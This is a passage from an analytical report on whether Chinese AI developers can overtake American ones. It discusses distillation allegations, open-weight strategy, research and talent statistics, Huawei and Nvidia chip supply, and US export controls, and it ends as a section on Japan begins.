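Anthropic has made the most specific accusations. Early in 2026 it alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CFR misattributes the whole total to DeepSeek. According to Business Standard, Anthropic alleged in a June letter to a US Senate committee that about 25,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks. That is about 27 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might need, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

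OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations. In April, the day before DeepSeek released V4, the White House accused Chinese actors of running industrial-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from American models. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, later accused Moonshot of using large-scale distillation to build Kimi K3.

Alibaba denied Anthropic's claim, and Moonshot had not responded to Kratsios when Business Standard reported on the dispute. The research firm IDC objects to the inference, common in the debate, that an open model that performs well must have been distilled improperly. IDC argues that closed developers could use the same reasoning to claim ownership of general technical progress. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed an open letter that defended legitimate distillation and called for targeted legal action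 against unlawful copying.

The evidence comes mainly from the accusers' own account records, which outsiders cannot check, and the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. But Anthropic gave specific numbers to a Senate committee, and several American companies have described the same pattern. Large-scale copying probably took place, but how much each Chinese company gained from it is much less certain.

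### How much of the catch-up distillation could explain

Distillation cannot have replaced pre-training. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case contained 5,000 tokens, a generous guess, the total would be 144 billion tokens. That is less than half a percent of the roughly 36 trillion tokens used to train Alibaba's large 2025 model.

The same number of exchanges would be a lot of material for post-training, however, where developers now make many of their gains. DeepSeek (2025) reported creating 85,000 complex instructions across 1,800 practice environments to train V3.2 as an agent. A single instruction can take dozens of exchanges to carry out, but 28.8 million exchanges could still cover several times as many tasks.

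The size of the benefit is harder to estimate. McGuire thinks distillation saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs, though he does not show how he arrives at this. Tom's Hardware projects a nine-month lag if American companies block distillation, which would make distillation worth two or three months. Some of China's progress clearly has other sources. Claude's answers contain nothing about how to merge tokens in a cache or route them between experts, so DeepSeek could not have learned its efficiency methods from distilling Claude.

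A student model that only imitates its teacher will approach the teacher's level and then stop improving. It can do better on particular tasks if its developer filters out the teacher's mistakes, combines several teachers or adds reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, but those gains come from the developer's own work and chips. Outsiders also can't distill a company's best model while the company keeps it internal. A country that relied on distillation could stay close behind the leader for years without overtaking it.

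### Why most of these companies publish their weights

Publishing weights makes more commercial sense for a follower than for a leader. OpenAI and Anthropic can charge high prices for the best models, and would lose much of that income if anyone could download them. A company with the second-best model has less income to lose, and it needs a way to attract customers who have never heard of it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes openness as a way for Chinese developers to win trust and users worldwide at the cost of revenue.

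Open weights also help with two problems specific to Chinese companies. Some foreign customers don't want to send confidential data to a Chinese server, and open weights let them run the model on their own machines. Chinese developers are also short of chips, and foreign companies that run the model themselves supply their own. DeepSeek admitted in April that it could not serve V4-Pro to most customers, and in November it limited how much free users could do.

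Larger companies can give a model away and make money from related services. Tencent published a preview of Hy4 under a permissive licence in August and has promised to release the final weights. OhmyNews interprets this as a plan to earn money from cloud services and WeChat rather than from the model.

### Signs that the best models may close

Alibaba, by contrast, has started to move away from publishing its models' weights. In August it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which would have been a first for its top "Max" line. Three months later it offered the preview of Qwen4-Max only through a monthly subscription, with no plan to publish the weights, and did not disclose the model's size.

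The Chinese government may also restrict openness. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the core technology of models that reach certain thresholds. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists these as two trillion parameters, 10²⁶ computing operations or a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. V4-Pro is below the parameter and computing thresholds, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, with three trillion parameters, is above the parameter threshold. The top-ten rule matters most for leadership because it would cover any Chinese model that took the lead.

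The draft does not ban open models or restrict online access to Chinese models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI would get simplified procedures such as automatic licences. Developers must already register certain exports while the government finishes the rules. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the model's weights in early November.

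Moonshot removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and said it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If Moonshot kept to this aim, it would have to weaken the hacking ability of any model that led the world in hacking before publishing it.

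So far only Alibaba has clearly retreated from openness, and most of the leading Chinese models remain open. But companies have less commercial reason to keep their models open as they approach the lead, and the government's draft rules apply most strongly to the best models. The Chinese model with the best chance of overtaking American ones is therefore the most likely to stay closed.

### The price war

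China has more than 1,100 large language models, and their developers compete mainly on price. A million tokens of output cost about $0.60 from DeepSeek and $2.50 from Tencent in November, compared with $14 for OpenAI's year-old GPT-5.2, according to OhmyNews. DeepSeek's and Tencent's chatbots are free. McGuire suspects that government subsidies help keep DeepSeek's prices low. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, warns that the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030 and thinks many companies will have to drop out before the rest can make money.

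American companies can cut prices too. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, OpenAI cut the price of one of its cheaper models by 80% the day before DeepSeek released an improved V4-Flash at the end of July. A Chinese developer whose main attraction is price then has to cut its own price again or offer a better model, which costs more to train.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can use income from their other businesses to cover years of AI losses, but the start-ups need investors who will wait for returns. DeepSeek may have found unusually patient ones. Venture capital funds usually want to sell their stakes within a few years, but the new shareholders listed in etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) are mostly industrial companies, including China Mobile, the battery maker CATL and several chip firms. Many of them could profit from DeepSeek's growth as suppliers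 or customers even if DeepSeek earned little.

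## Does a country's research output show who will lead?

China publishes more AI research than any other country, and some commentators expect this to matter more than its shortage of chips. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, for example, argues that cultural and structural conditions are central to the competition, and points to Chinese models built by people who never left the country. But so far, the amount of research a country publishes has been a poor guide to whether it builds the best models.

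### What the counts include

These figures come from the AI Index by Stanford HAI. The Index gives less detail for Japan than for China and the United States.

| Measure | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | not listed |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | not listed |
| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 41 | 46 | not among the ten places listed |
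| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | about 4% |
| Citations of AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% | 6.9% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | not among the seven places listed |

The count of papers covers about 258,000 English-language computer science publications that software classified as AI research. A paper with authors in China and the United States counts once for each country. The database has no country for 39% of the papers. Among the rest, China's share was 29% and America's was 12%. Only about 13% of the papers deal with generative AI, while nearly half deal with computer vision, such as software that recognises objects in pictures. A paper on spotting tumours in scans counts as much as one on training a language model.

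In its count of the most-cited papers, the Index assigns each organisation to the country of its headquarters, so a paper from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as American. ResNet, a famous 2016 paper on image recognition, came from that laboratory, according to The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*. The Index also counts Hong Kong separately from China, and Hong Kong had 15 of the top 100 papers in 2024. Including them could put China ahead of the United States, but some of those papers probably have authors in both Hong Kong and mainland China, and adding the two totals would count those papers twice.

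**Patents.** The Index assigns a patent to the country whose patent office granted it first, wherever the inventor lives, so an American company that patented an invention first in China would add to China's 74%. About 44% of Chinese patents go ten years without a citation from a later patent, compared with 32% of Japanese patents and 19% of American ones, though the Index notes that researchers dispute how well citations measure a patent's importance. Japan's share in the table is an estimate based on the Index's figure of 4.3 patents per 100,000 people, which is close to the American rate of 4.7.

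Epoch AI picks its list of notable models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or being highly cited, so it need not be near the frontier. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, although Anthropic's best models were more capable than Alibaba's.

The Index also counts about 6,300 leading AI authors and inventors in Japan and 220,500 in the United States. Japan ranks behind Singapore, which has about a twentieth of Japan's population. The count leaves out China. It also relies on career information from the open web, so it may miss many Japanese researchers.

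### Where top researchers train and work

Several studies count people instead of papers. They mostly follow the method of MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which looks up where authors at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, studied and where they work. The country of an author's first degree is used as a rough proxy for where the author comes from. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* did the same for the December 2025 conference, using a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors.

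| NeurIPS | Authors with a first degree from China | Of these, share who stayed in China | All authors working in China | All authors working in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | about a third | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | nearly half | 58% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 | about half | 68% | 37% | 32% |

The Economist counted 76 top researchers in Japan in 2025, compared with 2,152 in China, 1,810 in the United States and 244 in South Korea.

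Chinese researchers have mostly stayed in America despite China's rise. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had earned their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

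The ten who went to China included two start-up founders, one of them Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, and two people who took senior posts at large technology companies. A few returnees can therefore matter a great deal. The study covers only people who had settled in America by 2019, so it does not measure how many younger researchers never moved there.

Fewer AI researchers and developers seem to be moving to the United States. The AI Index finds that the number has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. The latest drop may be exaggerated, because people often update their online profiles months after they move. Researchers everywhere had also become less mobile before that drop. MacroPolo found that 42% of top researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019.

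Over a third of NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China, about as many as earned it in America. The share of Chinese-educated researchers seems to be lower among the people who build American frontier models. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

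### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is the best test of whether China can build near-frontier models with people it trained itself. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined the researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. Zegart and Johnston's update for the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and their 356 authors, up to the V4 report of April 2026.

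Of the 271 authors whose careers could be traced, 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution, and most of them are now in China. These 80 are the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. In the first study, 63% of the people with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

The claim that DeepSeek's team was educated entirely in China, which Brookings repeats, is therefore too strong for the company as a whole. It may hold for the core contributors to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. The Economist reports that none of them had a foreign degree. This does not contradict the Hoover figures, because a researcher could have spent a year at an American university without earning a degree there.

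Isolated beginners probably could not have built DeepSeek, but most of its staff whose backgrounds can be traced did not need American training. American visa policy can affect where some Chinese researchers end up, but it can't stop China from producing people who can build strong models.

### Why more papers have not meant better models

China was already ahead in papers and citations in 2024, but two years later the best models were still American. Research output is an even poorer guide for India and Europe. In 2024, India published 7.6% of AI papers and Europe received 19.5% of citations, both more than the United States. Yet the Index lists only two notable models from Europe in 2025 and none from India. Even if every Google model counted as European, Europe would have at most 14, compared with 50 for the United States.

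One reason is that companies build the frontier models and publish little about how they do it. OpenAI, for example, has little reason to tell Anthropic how it trains its models. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities on their own produced one. But the number of industry papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. The count of six seems to leave out papers that companies wrote with universities, since Google alone contributed to seven.

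Universities reward publication. The Economist notes that scientists in China often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. If a Stanford professor joins OpenAI and stops publishing, America's research count falls even though its leading developer has gained a good researcher. Conference figures therefore probably understate the American workforce at the frontier, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

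China's advantage also shrinks among the most highly rated papers. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist in Seattle, analysed the 5,356 papers accepted at ICLR 2026, another leading conference. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that Tsinghua University alone had 332 of them. According to the Taiwanese news site cnyes, institutions in mainland China contributed to 43.7% of the papers and American ones to 31.9%. Among the papers chosen for oral presentation, however, the American share was about 40% and the Chinese share 30%.

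A developer needs chips to test an idea from a paper and use it in a large model, so compute has been a better predictor of leadership than research output.

### Could the research pay off later?

Research can take years to affect models. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and GPT-4 appeared six years later. China first overtook the United States in papers at NeurIPS in 2025, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), which cites figures from AI World, a project that maps the AI industry. If papers take several years to lead to better models, it is too early to say that China's have failed to produce them.

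Chinese researchers also appear to be inventing more of their own methods. The Stanford Review, a student publication, argues that as late as 2021 Chinese universities were mostly adapting American ideas. Researchers from Tsinghua and ByteDance then won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2024 for a new way to generate images. A year later, a researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three papers that AI World lists as the conference's best. A few prizes are weak evidence of a general change, but they are consistent with China's growing share of the most-cited papers.

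But a published discovery doesn't necessarily benefit the country it came from, because developers elsewhere can use it. Google invented the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Other developers can use DeepSeek's published efficiency methods in the same way. The inventors still have a head start, and they may leave practical knowledge out of the paper. That could put them some months ahead, which is significant when Chinese developers are only six or seven months behind.

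The argument from talent is stronger, because a rival can copy a paper more easily than it can hire away a research team. The Economist cites figures from the data firm Digital Science showing that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, and that 47% of China's are students. If China solved its chip shortage, it would have plenty of people ready to use the new chips. The Economist calculates that top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one in 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. That projection is based on authors at one conference, and it doesn't measure how good their models would be.

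Research might also spread less freely. In March 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS published rules that appeared to ban Chinese companies sanctioned by America, including Huawei and SenseTime. They apologised and reversed the decision four days later, but Chinese scientific bodies had already called for a boycott and withdrawn travel funding. The Wire China reports that the episode strengthened the case in China for a research system independent of America.

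If Chinese scientists moved their best work to outlets that foreigners could not easily read, more of the benefit from their discoveries would go to Chinese developers. China's count of conference papers might also fall, as America's does when researchers join secretive companies. A drop in Chinese papers at NeurIPS would then be poor evidence that Chinese research was getting weaker.

### Which measures have matched capability?

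Total papers, citations and patents have not shown which country has the best models. The count of notable models does put the United States first, but this is partly circular, because Epoch AI can count a model as notable for advancing the state of the art.

Counts of the most-cited papers have been a better guide to who leads. The United States had more of these papers than China in every year from 2021 to 2024, although its margin shrank from 31 papers to five. Chinese models were also catching up during this period, so the measure matched both the leader and the trend. But four years is a short record, and the measure is becoming less useful as companies publish less of their important work.

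In 2019 and 2022, far more top researchers, as counted by conference authorship, worked in America than in China, and America also had the best models. In 2025 China led this count for the first time, but the best models were still American. If the count predicts capability several years ahead, Chinese models should catch up around the end of the decade. If American models are still clearly ahead by then, that would be good evidence that counting conference authors can't predict which country will lead.

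Research strength is more useful for identifying serious competitors than for predicting which of them will lead. China and the United States had the most top-cited papers, NeurIPS researchers and notable models, and every other country was far behind on all three. A country with as few leading researchers as Japan has in these data would probably need to hire many from abroad to challenge either of them.

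## Can China get the computing power it would need to lead?

China has the researchers to compete for the lead, but it probably won't have enough chips before 2030. American export controls keep Nvidia from selling its best chips there. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier partly by using American chips that they bought, smuggled in or rented abroad. In November 2026 the United States began to restrict the rentals too.

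### How much compute China has

Researchers often count compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a chip with half its peak speed counts as half an H100-equivalent. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. China had about two million at the end of 2025, or around 12% of the total, judging by Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up roughly a third of China's compute. Using customs and production data, Epoch AI estimates that China has a similar share, 10%, of the compute added since 2022, while the United States has 72%.

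An earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), gave China 15% and the United States about 75%. The two counts used different methods, so China's share has not necessarily fallen since then. Pilz and colleagues listed individual AI supercomputers from public information, and their list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, according to the statistics site *US vs China*. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures from this kind of data as a lower bound because little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

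These counts exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out.

A country's share of AI compute is also a poor guide to the largest model it could train. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier labs. China's two million H100-equivalents exceed the roughly 1.2 million in the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but China's chips are spread across many companies and are of several incompatible kinds.

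### Where the chips come from

Chinese companies can legally buy some Nvidia chips. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply with American rules, but in August 2025 Beijing warned companies to avoid it over security and quality concerns, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). The United States later allowed licences to export the more powerful H200, provided that this would not reduce supply for American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. A change in American sales policy could therefore affect China's computing power more in the next few years than its domestic chip production does.

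Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

The number of AI chips smuggled into China is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that it was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. It made one estimate from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of sales inside China, and the two overlap substantially. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. CFR reports that, according to US officials,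 DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. DeepSeek's technical report does not name the chips the company used.

The remaining source is domestic production, mainly Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so its output equals 23 million H100-equivalents, compared with 880,000 for Huawei. Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI chips, so adding its Chinese rivals would change little. Nvidia also has American competitors. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's output for the year.

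### The two manufacturing bottlenecks

**Lithography.** Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon by shining light through a patterned mask. The finest circuits require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's chips, has older machines that use light with a longer wavelength. It can still print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and leaves more room for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's newest chips, fits about 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030.

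Huawei could make up for sparse transistors with larger pieces of silicon, called dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly, the share of usable dies is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%, which implies a D of about 0.0026. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. This probably explains why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950. With the phone chip's defect rate, that change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

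Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of circuits. The export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding these layers. But the first stacked Ascend chip is due in 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack much denser layers in 2028.

**High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** A processor can only work as fast as its memory supplies data. AI chips therefore sit next to stacks of memory dies with thousands of short connections to the processor. Until recently, Huawei got its HBM from South Korea. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year shows how much depends on memory:

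| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, available from Chinese factories |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Mostly stockpiled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and may use 100,000 a month in 2028. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives a total gap in computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

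In an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China produces 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Even if China had ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei's output would be only 11% of Nvidia's. These projections are rough, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

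### One Huawei chip and one Nvidia chip

Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's Rubin are both due in the second half of 2026. The makers' figures below come from Tom's Hardware, except the link speeds, which come from Epoch AI.

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin | Ascends per Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion | 17.5 |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | up to 22 TB/s | 5.5 |
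| Links to other chips | 2 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 1.8 |

One Rubin does as much arithmetic as 17 or 18 Ascends, but it moves only as much data to and from memory as five or six. Arithmetic matters most when a model trains or reads a long prompt. When a model writes an answer, the chip must reread the parameters from memory for every token, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. The ratio of 17.5 therefore overstates Huawei's disadvantage in answering users. It also leaves out price. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's current B300, and finds that the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but has the same bandwidth per dollar.

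For training, the ratio probably understates the gap, because a developer has to split the work among many more chips, and chips are idle while they wait for each other's results. Huawei tries to reduce this waiting by connecting up to 8,192 chips in one high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. But chips at opposite ends of Huawei's system share links that can become congested, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

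DeepSeek ran into such problems in 2025 when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices to help, but the training never succeeded, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to answer users. That attempt predates the Ascend 950, so it is better evidence of where Huawei started than of what its newest chips can do.

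### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The US has expanded its export controls mostly by closing gaps in earlier versions. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The rule's limit depended partly on how fast a chip could communicate with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower links. A year later, BIS replaced that test with one based on performance for a given chip area. It also extended licence requirements to 43 countries through which chips might reach China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

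The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped how many advanced chips dozens of other countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Renting computing capacity remained legal throughout. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had advised that its rules did not cover selling this capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reverses this. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,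 Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on an export version of the H100. On 758 of those chips, training would take about five months. V4-Pro needed about three times as much compute, so it would take 15 months. The threshold allows experiments and small models, but a company that wants a new flagship model every six months needs far more chips.

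The rule allows exceptions. BIS will consider licences case by case, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exemption for recommendation systems used by social media companies and online shops, an exemption that a data centre could abuse by mislabelling its work. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because the agency thought it needed one.

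### Did the rule delay Zhipu's model?

Z.ai (Zhipu) missed a planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, attributes the delay to reduced access to advanced chips. That link is less certain in the Reuters report, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Two anonymous sources said the model was late. One blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

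The chip rule is also unlikely to have caused the delay so far, given its dates. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Some suppliers may have acted early. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. But the delay is better evidence that blocking distillation hurts Z.ai than that the chip rule does.

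Moonshot, which rents the chips it trains on, mostly abroad, will provide a clearer test. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that if the company loses all overseas access, it expects major releases to come a year or more apart instead of six months, and that chips in China could not make up the shortfall. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so the usual schedule would put the next major model in January 2027, but the source expects Kimi K4 around the middle of that year. Moonshot is also looking for chips to rent in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

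### Do the controls hold China back or speed it up?

Chris McGuire of CFR thinks the controls helped create America's seven-month lead and that closing the loopholes would extend it to years. If he is right, Chinese developers should be short of chips, and their models should fall further behind as American compute grows.

China is short of computing power. DeepSeek could not offer V4-Pro to most customers when it came out, and most of Huawei's 2026 chips use either foreign HBM or slower memory. But after four years of controls, Chinese models' lag in late 2026 was about the same as its average since 2023. McGuire says this is because China kept getting American technology through smuggling and distillation, and rentals also helped. The November rule makes this explanation easier to test. If it cuts off most rentals and Chinese models are still six or seven months behind at the end of 2027,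 his forecast of a lead measured in years will look much weaker.

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity forces China to build its own supply chain and use its chips better. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives examples of Chinese companies changing how they run models to suit the chips they have. The controls could also help Huawei improve its software faster, because the more developers have to use Ascend chips, the more faults they find. Huawei can then fix those faults and use what it learns to design its next chip. These critics expect more efficient models, Chinese chips good enough to run and then train leading models, and eventually independence from American suppliers.

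The first of these predictions has come true, as DeepSeek's methods show. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips also now run popular models and are starting to train some, and DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Ascend. Training a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips would be much stronger evidence. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats that as a claim to investigate. Even if it is true, the model's size doesn't show that it performs well.

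It is also hard to know how much of this progress the controls caused. Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 when American rules allowed them. The controls on lithography and HBM directly limit how many chips Huawei can make, however much demand they create for them. The evidence favours McGuire's side for the rest of this decade, at least on the supply of chips. The argument that controls speed up China's self-sufficiency depends mainly on what happens in the 2030s.

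Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the gap between Chinese and American models would widen in the near term, but that the shift to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable later. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese chip industry, calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

### Money and electricity

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. Estimates for China are much rougher. A 2025 comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put American companies' investment at four to five times Chinese companies'. If that ratio still held, Chinese companies would spend $145 billion to $180 billion in 2026.

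*US vs China* cites the AI Index for a much wider gap in private AI investment in 2025, $285.9 billion in the US compared with $12.4 billion in China. That measure mostly counts investors' money going into private companies. It leaves out government funds and whatever Alibaba or ByteDance spend from their own profits, so it is a poor guide to spending on data centres. However, China's six leading AI companies do have less income to invest. Epoch AI estimates their AI revenue at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. More money would help only up to a point, because nobody is allowed to sell HBM to Huawei.

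Electricity is the one input where China is clearly ahead, with about twice America's generation, but this has not helped much because China is short of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for its computers. Matching Colossus 2 would take 14 such centres. They would use about 2.4 gigawatts, a fraction of one percent of China's electricity, but they would also need about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire production for 2026.

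Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips more practical to run, as Qian acknowledges. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, a single year's Huawei chips would need 25 to 38 gigawatts at Horinger's efficiency, though newer chips should need less. Cheap electricity would become a major advantage if China had plenty of chips and the United States had trouble powering its own. The LessWrong discussion includes a similar forecast, in which China masters extreme ultraviolet lithography after 2030 just as American companies run short of power. An American power shortage by itself would help China less, because American companies could put their chips in other countries with spare electricity.

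## Could Japan, or another country outside the United States and China, reach the frontier?

Japan can buy the Nvidia chips that export controls keep out of China, yet no Japanese developer has trained a model close to the frontier. Japan's biggest AI project aims to build a model by 2030 that would have fewer parameters than the best Chinese model has now. France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also train their own models, but they are unlikely to lead this decade either. All four mainly want sovereign AI, which means models and computing capacity that a country controls without depending on foreign suppliers.

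### Noetra, the national project

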